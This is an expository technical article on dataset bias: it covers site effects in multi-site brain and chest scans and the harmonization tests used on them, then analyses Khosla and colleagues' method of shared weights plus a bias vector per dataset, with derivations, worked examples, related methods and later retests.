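Medical researchers use dataset classification to check whether scans from different hospitals are safe to combine. Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020), in *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, collected 35,320 brain scans from 17 studies. Their classifier used only the volumes and thicknesses of brain regions, which a program had measured from the scans. It identified the right study 71.5% of the time, compared with 5.9% by chance, or 7.8% after allowing for the studies' different sizes.

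Some of this came from differences in who took part, since some studies had scanned children and others elderly people. A classifier given only age and sex reached 37.9%. The rest probably came from differences in scanners and procedures, and from unrecorded differences between the participants.

Wachinger and colleagues then applied ComBat, a method that adjusts measurements for the place where they were taken. It assumes that measurement f for person j at site i has the form

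$$Y_{ijf} = \alpha_f + \gamma_{if} + \beta_f \cdot k_j + \delta_{if}\,\varepsilon_{ijf},$$

where α_f is the overall average, γ_if is the site's shift, k_j holds the person's age and sex, δ_if is the site's spread and ε_ijf is what remains. ComBat removes the shift, divides the remainder by the spread, and keeps the effects of age and sex. With volumes alone, the adjustment reduced the accuracy of dataset classification from 69% to 50%. ComBat also made predictions of people's ages significantly more accurate when the researchers trained on 16 studies and tested on the seventeenth.

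A cruder adjustment, which gave every site the same average and spread, lowered the accuracy further, to 43%. But it also removed almost all of the relationship between brain volumes and age. Lower accuracy is therefore not necessarily an improvement, because the adjustment may have erased information that doctors need.

Simple corrections of the images often fail to hide the source. Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, trained a network to identify which of 41 sites had produced a brain scan. Its accuracy was 85% both before and after they matched the brightness of every scan to a common reference. Accuracy was still 54% with maps that recorded only how each brain's shape differed from a standard brain. When they assigned the scans at random to ten artificial sites, accuracy was at chance.

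Accuracy was even higher for chest X-rays. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, converted four collections to the same file format and size, cropped the images to the lungs and covered the corners where hospitals' markings usually appear. A ResNet-50 still identified which collection an image came from with 99.3% accuracy. Saleknia and Sabokrou's objection applies here too, because resizing does not remove traces of the original size, especially as the images in one collection, PadChest, had been smaller than the rest. Accuracy was 86.6% with maps showing only the position and shape of organs, compared with 25% by chance.

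The test can also make an adjustment seem to have worked when it hasn't. Researchers often train a site classifier on the original scans, apply it unchanged to the adjusted ones, and take a fall in accuracy as proof of success. In *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*, Islam, García Cuenco and colleagues (2026) found that blurring the scans cut such a classifier's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.07, about chance, although blurring had not made the sites more alike. On scans adjusted by a method called HACA3, the unchanged classifier scored 0.25, but one trained on the adjusted scans scored 0.75. Islam and colleagues therefore recommend training new classifiers after any adjustment.

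High accuracy also needs controls. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that classifiers could readily identify the site from the embeddings of two networks trained on large collections of brain scans. This alone does not show that training taught the networks to notice the site. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested a different kind of network and found that the site could be identified just as well from an untrained copy. It could also be identified just as well from the scan itself, reduced to a grid of 12 by 12 by 12 points, with a score of 0.95 on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect.

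Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis hardly changed Rahbar's scores, but the people at each site may have differed in other ways. Scanning the same people at every site would rule out such differences. *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* did this with travelling volunteers. According to Rahbar, the differences due to equipment and to recruitment were each about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.

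Rahbar also took the trained network's embeddings and removed the directions that identified the site. This cut the site score from 0.94 to 0.07 but did not significantly improve predictions of sex or autism at sites left out of training. When he removed these directions at all five levels of the network, the overlap between its outlines of brain structures at new sites and the reference outlines fell from 0.84 to 0.18. Removing the same number of random directions left the overlap at 0.83.

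## Learning shared weights and a separate bias for each dataset

When researchers pool several datasets for training, they know which one each image came from, and a training method can use that information. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, including Torralba and Efros, developed such a method in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (2012). It learns one weight vector shared by all the datasets, plus a correction for each dataset that captures what is peculiar to it. For images from a new dataset, the method uses only the shared vector.

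### The model and its objective

Suppose there are n datasets that contain the same kind of object, say cars. Dataset i has s_i examples, each a feature vector x of m numbers with a label y of +1 or −1. The method learns the common weights w, which Khosla and colleagues call the visual world weights, and a dataset bias vector Δ_i for each dataset. The model for dataset i is their sum,

$$w_i = w + \Delta_i ,$$

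so it scores an image by w · x + Δ_i · x. If the cars in one dataset nearly always stand on a street, its bias vector can put extra weight on street-like features, and w needs less of that weight.

Khosla and colleagues wanted the common weights to do well on average across datasets, even if they weren't the best on any of them. They also wanted each dataset's own model to be the best on that dataset, even if it didn't work on others.

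To write down the objective, let ℓ(z) = max(0, 1 − z) be the hinge loss, which is the shortfall from the margin that the ordinary SVM penalises with its slack values. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta_i\|^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{s_i}\big(C_1\,\ell(y_j^i\, w\cdot x_j^i) + C_2\,\ell(y_j^i\,(w+\Delta_i)\cdot x_j^i)\big)\Big].$$

- The first term keeps the common weights small, as in an ordinary SVM.
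- The second keeps the bias vectors small, so a dataset's model departs from the common weights only where this lowers the loss on its examples by enough.
- The C₁ term is the loss of the common weights on every example from every dataset.
- The C₂ term is the loss of each dataset's own model on that dataset's examples. An error by the Caltech-101 model on a SUN image adds nothing to it.

The ratio of C₁ to C₂ sets how much weight training gives to the performance of w alone, relative to how well each dataset's model fits its own data. Khosla and colleagues set C₂ to a fraction of C₁. The parameter λ controls how far the dataset models can move from the shared weights, and as it grows, the bias vectors shrink towards zero.

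The objective is convex, so any local minimum is also global. This is why Khosla and colleagues chose a plain sum for w_i. They mention that the relationship could be multiplicative or non-linear instead, but this would probably require a different training procedure.

### Training, one example at a time

The hinge loss has a kink at the margin, so the method uses a subgradient, which is a gradient with some valid slope filled in at the kink. Let J_i be the examples in dataset i that the common weights fit badly, meaning that y w · x is below 1, and let K_i be those that the dataset's own model fits badly, meaning that y (w + Δ_i) · x is below 1. The subgradients are

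$$g_w = w - \sum_{i=1}^n\Big[C_1\sum_{j\in J_i} y_j^i x_j^i + C_2\sum_{j\in K_i} y_j^i x_j^i\Big], \qquad g_{\Delta_i} = \lambda\Delta_i - C_2\sum_{j\in K_i} y_j^i x_j^i ,$$

and each step subtracts a multiple of them, with a step size α that decreases over time:

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\, g_w, \qquad \Delta_i \leftarrow \Delta_i - \alpha\, g_{\Delta_i}.$$

Khosla and colleagues estimated the sums from one example per step and set α to 0.2 divided by the step number. They also kept a cache of examples, similar to the one Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2009) used in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part-Based Models* when searching for hard negatives (images that lack the object but look as if they contain it). Training on four datasets with more than 30,000 examples took about eight minutes on one processor core.

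One step shows how the source of an image changes its effect. Let the first feature be a car-like shape and the second a street in the background. Take C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0.5, with

$$w = (1, 0), \qquad \Delta_A = (0, 1), \qquad \Delta_B = (0, -1).$$

In dataset A a street points towards "car", and in dataset B it points away. The next example is a car with an indistinct shape on a street, x = (0.5, 1). The common weights give it a score of 0.5, which is below 1, so the C₁ term pulls w towards x whichever dataset the image came from. The C₂ term depends on the dataset:

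| Source of the image | Score from its own model | Pull on w | Pull on its bias vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | (1, 1) · x = 1.5 | 1 × x = (0.5, 1) | None |
| Dataset B | (1, −1) · x = −0.5 | (1 + 0.5) × x = (0.75, 1.5) | 0.5 × x = (0.25, 0.5) |

With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the slight shrinkage from the first two terms of the objective, the image from B would move w to (1.075, 0.15) and Δ_B to (0.025, −0.95), raising its score under B's model from −0.5 to −0.25. If the same image came from A, it would move w only to (1.05, 0.1).

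A's bias vector already accounts for cars on streets, so another image of a car on a street from A raises the common weight on streets two thirds as much as one from B would. In general, the effect is reduced by a fraction C₂/(C₁ + C₂), which is small if C₂ is much smaller than C₁.

### What ends up in the common weights

The 2012 paper does not work out what w looks like when training has finished, but it follows from setting both subgradients to zero. The second one gives

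$$\lambda\Delta_i = C_2\sum_{j\in K_i} y_j^i x_j^i ,$$

and substituting this into the first gives

$$w = C_1\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j\in J_i} y_j^i x_j^i + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta_i .$$

Examples exactly on the margin enter these sums with a weight between 0 and 1. The common weights are therefore the sum of two parts. The first is a sum over all the examples that w itself fits badly, much as in an ordinary SVM, and the second is λ times the sum of the bias vectors. The datasets' biases cancel in the second part where they point in opposite directions and add up where they agree.

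As λ goes to infinity, the bias vectors Δ_i go to zero, every w_i approaches w, and the two loss terms combine into one. The model then reduces to an ordinary SVM trained on the pooled data with cost C₁ + C₂. Khosla and colleagues also describe the ordinary SVM as the special case of their model in which every Δ_i is zero.

At λ = 0 the bias vectors are not penalised, so each w_i can take whatever value minimises the loss on its own dataset, regardless of w. The C₂ term then has no influence on w, which minimises ½‖w‖² plus the C₁ term. This is again an ordinary SVM on the pooled data, now with penalty parameter C₁. The paper describes λ = 0 as giving independent weights for each dataset, which is true of the dataset models but not of the common weights, the only weights used on an unseen dataset.

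So the common weights can differ from those of pooled training only for values of λ in between. A small problem with an exact solution shows by how much. Each image has two features, the vehicle's shape and the background, each +1 if it suggests a car and −1 if it suggests a motorbike. The shape is always right. Dataset A has three images, all with the background that matches the vehicle, and dataset B has one image, with the wrong background. Multiplied by its label, each image from A is (1, 1) and the one from B is (1, −1). With C₁ = 0.1 and C₂ = 0.05, the solutions are:

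| λ | Common weight on shape | Common weight on background | Background relative to shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled SVM, cost 0.1) | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.50 |
| 1/7 | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.250 | 0.45 |
| 3 or more (pooled SVM, cost 0.15) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.50 |

We can check the formula against the row for λ = 1/7, where the bias vectors are Δ_A = (0.175, 0.175) and Δ_B = (0.35, −0.35). The first part of w is 0.1 × (4, 2) = (0.4, 0.2), because w gives every image a score below 1. The second part is λ(Δ_A + Δ_B) = (0.525, −0.175)/7 = (0.075, −0.025). Their sum is w = (0.475, 0.175).

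At the best value of λ, the method reduces the relative weight on the background by about a quarter. Some of that weight remains because A's three images still outnumber B's one in the C₁ term. The best λ is fairly small here, and the method has no effect when λ is 3 or more. A team would have to choose λ by experiment, for instance by holding out each of its training datasets in turn, because results on a dataset used in training don't show how well w will work on a new one.

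### Why only the common weights go to a new dataset

A new dataset has its own bias, but without examples from it there is no way to estimate its bias vector. A known bias vector would help only if the new dataset happened to resemble the one that vector came from. The second term of the objective penalises departures from zero equally in all directions, so zero is the natural guess for an unknown bias vector, and the weights for the new dataset are then just the shared weights w.

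The C₁ term trains the shared weights w to work on their own. Without it, w would be trained only as part of the sums w + Δ_i and might be of little use alone.

### One SVM on copied features

The whole problem can also be rewritten as a single SVM, a step that the 2012 paper does not take. Put the common weights and the rescaled bias vectors end to end in one long vector,

$$W = (w,\ \sqrt{\lambda}\,\Delta_1,\ \dots,\ \sqrt{\lambda}\,\Delta_n).$$

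Half its squared length is exactly the first two terms of the objective. Then replace each example x from dataset i with two longer ones:

$$\phi_0(x) = (x,\ 0,\ \dots,\ 0), \qquad \phi_i(x) = (x,\ 0,\ \dots,\ x/\sqrt{\lambda},\ \dots,\ 0),$$

where the second copy of x sits in the block that belongs to dataset i. Multiplying out gives W · φ₀(x) = w · x and W · φ_i(x) = (w + Δ_i) · x. The objective is therefore that of an ordinary SVM with (n + 1)m features and twice as many examples, in which the φ₀ versions have cost C₁ and the φ_i versions cost C₂.

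In this form, the C₁ term means that every training image appears twice, once with its dataset marked and once without the mark. Images from unseen datasets also have no mark, so the unmarked copies train the model for the situation it will meet in use.

The inner products of the marked copies show what λ does:

$$\phi_i(x)\cdot\phi_k(x') = \begin{cases}(1+1/\lambda)\; x\cdot x' & \text{if } i = k\\ x\cdot x' & \text{if } i \ne k.\end{cases}$$

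An SVM depends on its data only through these inner products, which measure similarity. Two images from the same dataset count as 1 + 1/λ times as similar as they would if they came from different datasets. With λ = 1 the factor is 2, and with a very large λ the source makes almost no difference.

For λ > 0 the solution is also unique, because the objective contains the full squared length of W. Exactly one split between common weights and biases is therefore optimal, but it isn't necessarily the right one.

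### Multi-task learning and Daumé's feature copying

Khosla and colleagues took the basic structure from multi-task learning, in which a model learns several related tasks together. In *Regularized Multi-Task Learning* (2004), Theodoros Evgeniou and Massimiliano Pontil had proposed giving each task its own weight vector, the sum of a vector common to all tasks and a task-specific one. If each dataset is treated as a task, Evgeniou and Pontil's objective is the one above without the C₁ term.

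The earlier method was designed to improve performance on each individual task, and the common vector let the tasks share information. Khosla and colleagues call this the crucial difference from their own method, because nothing in the earlier objective makes the common vector work alone. When they tested that vector by itself, it did worse than an ordinary SVM trained on the pooled data.

With C₁ = 0, the formula for the optimum becomes w = λΣΔ_i. Replacing Δ_i with w_i − w and solving for w gives

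$$w = \frac{\lambda}{1+n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i = \frac{n\lambda}{1+n\lambda}\,\bar w ,$$

where w̄ is the average of the dataset models. The common vector is just that average, somewhat shrunk. With four datasets and λ = 1 it is 0.8 times the average. *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (2020) derives the same result for a squared loss, and it holds for any loss that depends only on the sums w + Δ_i. Substituting it back turns the first two terms of the objective into

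$$\frac12\left[\frac{\lambda}{1+n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n\|w_i\|^2 + \frac{n\lambda^2}{1+n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n\|w_i-\bar w\|^2\right],$$

which penalises each dataset model for its size and for its distance from the average.

The advantage of averaging over the full method is that every dataset model counts equally, however many images its dataset has. In the small example with four images, dropping the C₁ term and choosing λ of 1/9 or less would make the common weight on the background exactly zero, because the backgrounds in A and B push that weight in opposite directions and A's larger number of images no longer matters. But that example has no noise, and the backgrounds in its two datasets mirror each other exactly.

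Some later papers leave out the C₁ term when they describe the 2012 method. *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* does this in its reinterpretation of the method, and so uses the average of the dataset models as the model for new data. This version is closer to Evgeniou and Pontil's method, and results for it don't necessarily apply to the method that Khosla and colleagues proposed.

In *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, Daumé (2007) arrived at much the same structure while working on text, using a ten-line preprocessing step that copied every feature before training. A feature vector x from the source domain, where labels are plentiful, became ⟨x, x, 0⟩, and one from the target domain, where the model is to be used, became ⟨x, 0, x⟩. The first block is shared by all domains and each of the others belongs to one domain, so K domains need K + 1 blocks.

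He illustrates this with the task of labelling words by part of speech, where the source is the *Wall Street Journal* and the target is computer hardware reviews. "The" is a determiner in both, so a model can learn its label with the general copy. "Monitor" is more often a verb in the newspaper and more often a noun in the reviews, and the model can learn this difference with the two specific copies.

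*Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) writes Daumé's method as two SVMs that share a general weight vector. In this form, the method corresponds to the 2012 objective with λ = 1 and no C₁ term. Daumé showed that copying the features makes two examples from the same domain twice as similar as two from different domains, and he suggested replacing the factor of 2 with an adjustable number. The 2012 objective has such a number, 1 + 1/λ.

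He also described the penalty on his two models as proportional to ‖w_s − w_t‖², where w_s and w_t are the weights for the source and the target. The general formula above, with n = 2 and λ = 1, is slightly different. Apart from the factor of ½, it gives

$$\tfrac13\left(\|w_s\|^2 + \|w_t\|^2 + \|w_s - w_t\|^2\right),$$

so the size of the models matters as much as the difference between them.

Daumé's method was for domain adaptation and needed labelled examples from the target domain, because it predicted labels there using both the general weights and the target's own. It did well in his experiments. In one, the task was to label parts of speech in medical abstracts, with 950,000 training examples from the newspaper and 11,000 from the abstracts. The method's error was 3.61%, compared with 4.15% for training on the abstracts alone and 5.43% for simple pooling.

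Daumé's method did poorly at dividing sentences into phrases on eight sections of the Brown corpus of American English. In each section, training on the source alone beat training on the target alone. Daumé thought the domains were so similar that extra copies of the features were unlikely to help. When he merged the eight sections into one target, his method again performed best.

These methods share a probabilistic interpretation. Penalising ½‖w‖² + (λ/2)‖w_i − w‖² is equivalent to assuming a prior in which the common weights are normally distributed around zero with variance 1, and each dataset's weights are normally distributed around the common weights with variance 1/λ. Finkel and Manning (2009), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Domain Adaptation*, used a prior of this kind, which keeps a feature's weight similar across domains unless the data strongly support a difference. They showed that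 Daumé's method is equivalent to theirs, except that it ties together settings that their method allows to be chosen separately.

In *Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Multisource Domain Adaptation*, Glandon and Iftekharuddin (2025) apply the same prior to deep networks that recognise human actions in videos. They present it as a balance between training one network on all the datasets and training a separate network on each, the two usual choices in their field. Their central network, too, has no loss of its own and learns only through its link to the others. The C₁ term does not belong in such a prior, because it counts every example a second time.

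Evgeniou, Micchelli and Pontil (2005), in *Learning Multiple Tasks with Kernel Methods*, had already proved a general version of the reduction to one SVM. They showed that learning many tasks with penalties of this type can be recast as learning a single task, using a suitable measure of similarity between examples from different tasks.

### Whether the common part is what generalises

Splitting each dataset's model into a common and a specific part doesn't guarantee that the common part will work on new data. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020), in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition*, point out that a given set of dataset models can be split in many ways. The small penalties in the 2012 objective select one split based on the size of the parts, but a small or frequent bias can still be harmful.

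Their example has a common feature e_c and a misleading one e_s. In dataset i, an example with label y is

$$x = y\,(e_c + \beta_i e_s) + \text{noise},$$

where β_i varies from dataset to dataset, anywhere between −1 and 2. The misleading feature sometimes points to the right class and sometimes to the wrong one, but on average it points to the right one, with a strength of 0.5. Pooled training therefore puts some weight on it, and averaging the dataset models does not get rid of it. If two dataset models are (1, 2) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 0.5).

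Piratla and colleagues propose that the common part should be perpendicular to every direction in which the datasets differ. The two models differ only in the second feature, so the common part becomes (1, 0). In a simulation with ten datasets of 100 examples each, pooled training gave the misleading feature a weight of 0.2 relative to the common feature, while their method gave it 0.03.

The rule depends on the datasets differing only in misleading features. Suppose the two dataset models have weights (2, 1) and (1, 0) for the same pair of features. The difference is (1, 1), and removing this direction from either model leaves (0.5, −0.5). The second feature, which was helpful in one dataset and neutral in the other, now counts against the object. This makes sense only if a new dataset could lie anywhere along the line through the two known ones, even far beyond either of them. Piratla and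 colleagues acknowledge that the rule also amplifies noise. They limit the number of directions their method removes because averaging the dataset models is better at reducing random errors.

They tested the parts of their objective separately on handwritten Devanagari characters. They treated each of 76 writers as a dataset and used images from 20 other writers for testing. They split only the neural network's last layer into shared weights and a bias for each dataset.

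| What training included | Accuracy on new writers |
|---|---|
| Loss of the common weights only (pooled training) | 85.5% |
| Loss of the dataset models only | 84.4% |
| Both losses | 85.8% |
| Both losses, and a common part perpendicular to the specific ones | 87.3% |

Piratla and colleagues list the loss computed with the common weights as a difference between their method and earlier ones, but the C₁ term in the 2012 objective of Khosla and colleagues is such a loss. The third row is therefore the closest to that objective. Adding this loss to the dataset models' loss improved the result by 1.4 points, which supports having a C₁ term. The combination was only 0.3 points better than pooled training, less than the variation between runs.

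The same doubt applies to current methods. A common way to adapt a large network is to freeze its weights W and train small additions to them, called LoRAs. Some methods for several datasets use one shared addition ΔW and a separate addition ΔW_i for each dataset, so the network applies W + ΔW + ΔW_i to an input from dataset i. In *Separating Shared and Domain-Specific LoRAs for Multi-Domain Learning*, Takama, Ding and colleagues (2025) note that nothing keeps the shared addition from learning what is specific to one dataset, and that any gain may come just from having more weights to train.

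They forced the two kinds of addition into perpendicular subspaces and also pushed the additions for different datasets apart. In their preferred design, this changed accuracy by at most one point on three action-video datasets, raising it on one and lowering it on the other two. In a second design, it lowered accuracy on the largest dataset by about three points. They tested on the same datasets they had trained on, where a shared part that contains some bias does little harm, so the results don't show whether the separation would help on a new dataset.

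### Assumptions

The method requires datasets with a category in common, the same kind of features for every image, and a record of which dataset each image came from. Khosla and colleagues also assume that one vector can describe the bias of a whole dataset, that the features are rich enough to capture the bias, and that the bias adds to the shared weights.

A single bias vector is plausible for a small collection with one origin, such as Caltech-101. It is less plausible for a collection like LAION, which combines stock photographs, shop pages and personal snapshots, because one vector would be a compromise between these sources. Splitting the collection by source and treating each part as a dataset would address this, but it requires knowing the sources.

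Adding a vector can only change the weight of each feature. It can make a street count for more in one dataset than in another, but it can't make a street count only when the vehicle is small in the frame, unless the features already include that combination. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017), which extends the approach to deep networks, accordingly describes the original as a method for linear models.

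The bias vectors also model only some kinds of difference between datasets. Δ_i changes how the classifier predicts the label from the image, so it can directly model differences in P_D(y | x), such as annotators disagreeing about what to call a car. No vector directly models differences in P_D(x), such as one dataset having more side views. Those differences affect the result only indirectly, when a linear classifier cannot fit side and front views equally well and the best compromise depends on the mixture.

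This method cannot remove a bias that all the datasets share. If nearly every mug in every dataset has its handle on the right, no dataset needs a separate correction, and the model learns that preference in the shared weights along with the shape of the mug. Adding more datasets helps only if some of them come from photographers with different habits.

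## Does the shared-weights method work?

Khosla and colleagues tested their method on PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09, using five kinds of object that all four contain (birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people). To find out whether the common weights would recognise these objects in a dataset not used in training, they held out each dataset in turn and trained on the other three. They then compared the common weights with a linear SVM trained on the same three datasets pooled.

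### Results on unseen datasets

The classification experiments matched small patches from all over each image to 256 typical patches, and recorded which of these occurred in the whole image, in each quarter and in each sixteenth. These 21 regions give 21 × 256 = 5,376 numbers per image. The features cover the background as well as the object, so a classifier can learn which surroundings are common in a dataset. The detection experiments used only edge directions inside the bounding box.

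The common weights beat the pooled SVM by 2.8 points of mean average precision in classification and 0.7 points in detection. Khosla and colleagues attribute the small detection gain to the difficulty of the task and the shortage of training examples in some datasets. Another likely reason is that a detector uses only the image inside the box, so it has less background bias to correct. Torralba and Efros had also found a smaller drop in performance between datasets for detection than for classification.

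Khosla and colleagues count 24 wins in 25 classification cases, but four datasets and five objects make only 20 tests. Their charts have five bars for each object, one for each held-out dataset and one for the average, so the count evidently includes the five averages. The one loss must have been in an individual test, because an average of four gains can't be negative. The method therefore won 19 of the 20 tests. The loss was for chairs, the only object whose chart extends below zero.

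A fair coin lands heads 19 or more times in 20 tosses only about once in 50,000 tries. Unlike coin tosses, these tests are not independent, since any two held-out datasets share two of their three training datasets, but luck is still an unlikely explanation for so many wins.

The size of the gains is less impressive. The chart for birds stops at 2 points, so no gain for birds was larger than that, while the chart for cars runs to 20. The 2012 paper gives only the gains and not the scores themselves, but *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* reports a later run of the method on unseen datasets with the same features:

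| Object | Average precision over the four unseen datasets | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 15.3 | 0.6 (SUN09) | 33.1 (LabelMe) |
| Car | 60.3 | 37.5 (PASCAL) | 70.6 (SUN09) |
| Chair | 20.1 | 5.3 (LabelMe) | 37.4 (SUN09) |
| Dog | 5.8 | 1.1 (SUN09) | 15.0 (PASCAL) |
| Person | 54.1 | 42.2 (SUN09) | 64.9 (LabelMe) |

The overall average is 31. If the original scores were similar, the pooled SVM scored about 28 and the method improved on it by about a tenth. Some of the 19 wins also mean little, because both recognisers hardly work on dogs and birds in SUN09, where scores are near 1.

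I also can't tell how much of the gain comes from tuning. The method has three settings (λ, C₁ and C₂) and the baseline has one. Khosla and colleagues say that they set C₂ to a fraction of C₁, but not how they chose the values. If they chose them by looking at the held-out datasets, the comparison favours their method.

### Results on datasets used in training

Khosla and colleagues also trained on all four datasets at once and tested on new images from each. The table gives average precision for cars, on a scale from 0 to 1.

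| Tested on | Common weights | Pooled SVM | Common weights plus that dataset's bias vector | SVM trained on that dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | 0.558 | 0.590 | 0.638 | 0.650 |
| LabelMe | 0.729 | 0.722 | 0.729 | 0.731 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.979 | 0.936 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| SUN09 | 0.568 | 0.549 | 0.603 | 0.597 |
| Average | 0.709 | 0.699 | 0.742 | 0.743 |

On all four datasets, the SVM trained on that dataset alone beat the pooled SVM, so adding the other datasets' images hurt performance. Adding that dataset's bias vector to the common weights recovered nearly all of the loss. But on average it did no better than training on the one dataset alone, so the method doesn't help here if you already have enough training images from the dataset of interest.

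The common weights beat the pooled SVM by 0.01 on average, entirely because of Caltech-101. On the other three datasets, the common weights average 0.618 and the pooled SVM averages 0.620.

On PASCAL the common weights lost by 0.032, plausibly because of the datasets' sizes. Pooled training counts every image equally, so it favors the dataset with the most car images. In the versions Tommasi and colleagues used, PASCAL had 1,434 car images, SUN had 777 and Caltech-101 had 123. If PASCAL's bias vector absorbs some of what is specific to its cars, the common weights will fit PASCAL less well and the smaller datasets better. Khosla and colleagues did not expect the common weights to be the best on any one dataset, so this loss is not a failure by their own standard.

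### What the bias vectors contain

If a bias vector describes its dataset, it should distinguish that dataset's images from those of other datasets. Khosla and colleagues tested this separately for cars and people, using 90 car images and 400 person images from each dataset. They ranked the images by Δ_i · x alone and measured how well each ranking put the images of a given dataset on top. A random ranking would score about 0.25.

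| Images from | Cars: own bias vector | Cars: best of the other three | People: own bias vector | People: best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | 0.572 | 0.314 | 0.445 | 0.382 |
| LabelMe | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.536 | 0.314 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.731 | 0.548 | 0.954 | 0.324 |
| SUN09 | 0.593 | 0.314 | 0.314 | 0.330 |

The dataset's own vector won in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is people in SUN09, where LabelMe's vector did slightly better.

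Khosla and colleagues call this surprising, because the vectors were not trained to identify datasets. The formula for the optimum makes it less surprising, since λΔ_i is a sum over images from dataset i alone, with cars added and other things subtracted. A vector built from a dataset's own cars will tend to give high scores to similar cars. An ordinary SVM trained on that dataset alone might pass the same test, but they did not report that comparison. The test is good evidence that the bias vectors hold information specific to their datasets, but it can't show that the common weights contain no such information.

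The vectors do make sense. For cars, the SUN09 vector gives most weight to the sky, the Caltech-101 vector to the centre of the image, and the LabelMe vector to streets and buildings. In detection, the LabelMe model gave higher scores to cars at an angle of about 45 degrees, the SUN09 model to front and back views, and the Caltech-101 model to side views.

### The retest with neural-network features

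Tommasi and colleagues retested the method in 2015 using the original code. For cars, cows, dogs and chairs, they took three to six datasets per object and held out one at a time. They ran each test twice, once with hand-designed patch features and once with features from the seventh layer of a neural network.

The method usually beat pooled training with the hand-designed features but usually lost to it with the neural-network features. For cows, neither approach matched a classifier trained on the target dataset, so some adaptation to the target may still be necessary.

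Their explanation is that more accurate features bring out the differences between datasets, which leaves less shared information for the method to use. Pooling all the images, by contrast, covers more of the ways the object can look.

The result is awkward for the 2012 paper, which assumes that the features are rich enough to capture the bias. Tommasi and colleagues found that neural-network features separate datasets much more accurately than the older features, so they meet this assumption better. If poor features had been holding the method back, switching to neural-network features should have improved its results.

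The explanation also seems incomplete, because pooled training depends on shared information too. If the datasets have less in common, both approaches should perform worse, so something else must explain why the shared-weights method declines more.

The method's objective may give part of the answer. Suppose an SVM trained on the pooled data with cost C₁ puts every training image on the right side of the margin. With its weights and zero bias vectors, both loss terms and the penalty on the bias vectors are zero, and no other weights give a lower objective. The method's solution is then the pooled SVM. The method can therefore differ from pooling only because of images that the pooled SVM fits badly. Better features leave fewer of these images, which would shrink the method's advantage but can't make it do worse than pooling.

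The loss may come from tuning. Tommasi and colleagues tried 72 combinations of the three settings and kept the one whose common weights did best on the source datasets, but performance on known datasets is a poor guide to performance on an unknown one.

Another retest from the same year complicates the picture. *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders* (2015) used features from the sixth layer of such a network and measured the share of images classified correctly:

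| Held-out data | Shared-weights method | Pooled linear SVM |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | 54.3% | 58.9% |
| LabelMe | 58.1% | 52.5% |
| Caltech-101 | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| SUN09 | 54.2% | 49.1% |
| Average of these four | 63.5% | 59.9% |
| Average on four tests with office objects | 81.9% | 83.3% |

On the original four datasets, the method kept its advantage even with neural-network features, again except on PASCAL. It did worse on the office objects, mostly because of one test (70.0% against 76.1%) where the training images came only from a webcam and a digital SLR camera.

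Neural-network features make the result unreliable, though they do not always reverse it. A small neural network with one hidden layer, trained on the pooled features without information about which dataset each image came from, scored 65.5% on the original four datasets. A more flexible classifier helped more than using that information.

### When the common part can be recovered

Piratla and colleagues, who proposed making the common part perpendicular to the directions in which the datasets differ, also work out when this recovers the true common part. They write the model for dataset i as

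$$w_i = w_c + W_s\gamma_i ,$$

where w_c is the common part, the k columns of W_s are the directions in which the datasets can differ, and γ_i holds k numbers that describe dataset i. The 2012 method gives every dataset a bias vector of its own. Here the datasets build their bias vectors from the same few directions, which is called a low-rank model. With 76 datasets, 1,000 features and k = 2, there are 2,152 numbers to learn for the biases instead of 76,000.

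The split is unique under two conditions:

- The common part is perpendicular to all k directions.
- The datasets vary along every one of those directions, which takes at least k + 1 datasets.

We can then take any dataset's model and remove the directions in which the models differ, and what remains is w_c.

The need for k + 1 datasets seriously limits the 2012 experiments. Holding out one of the four datasets leaves three for training, and three models can differ in only two directions. If viewpoint, background, framing and image quality all vary between datasets, and each affects the weights in its own way, no analysis of three models can separate all these factors from the object.

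Models estimated from real data also contain noise, so they differ slightly in every possible direction. The sensible choice is then the split that comes closest to the estimated models for a given k:

$$\min_{w_c,\,W_s,\,\gamma}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \|w_i - w_c - W_s\gamma_i\|^2 \quad\text{with } w_c \text{ perpendicular to } W_s .$$

Within the k directions, the specific part can fit every model perfectly. Outside them, the best single vector is the average of the models. The solution is therefore to find the k directions in which the models vary most around their average w̄, and to remove those directions from w̄:

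$$w_c = \bar w - U_kU_k^{\top}\bar w ,$$

where the columns of U_k are unit vectors along those directions. With k = 0, this is the plain average.

Suppose three datasets give the models (1, 2, 0.1), (1, −1, 0.1) and (1, 0.5, 0.4). Their average is (1, 0.5, 0.2), and they vary most in the second feature and a little in the third.

| Directions removed | Common part |
|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5, 0.2) |
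| One | (1, 0, 0.2) |
| Two | (1, 0, 0) |

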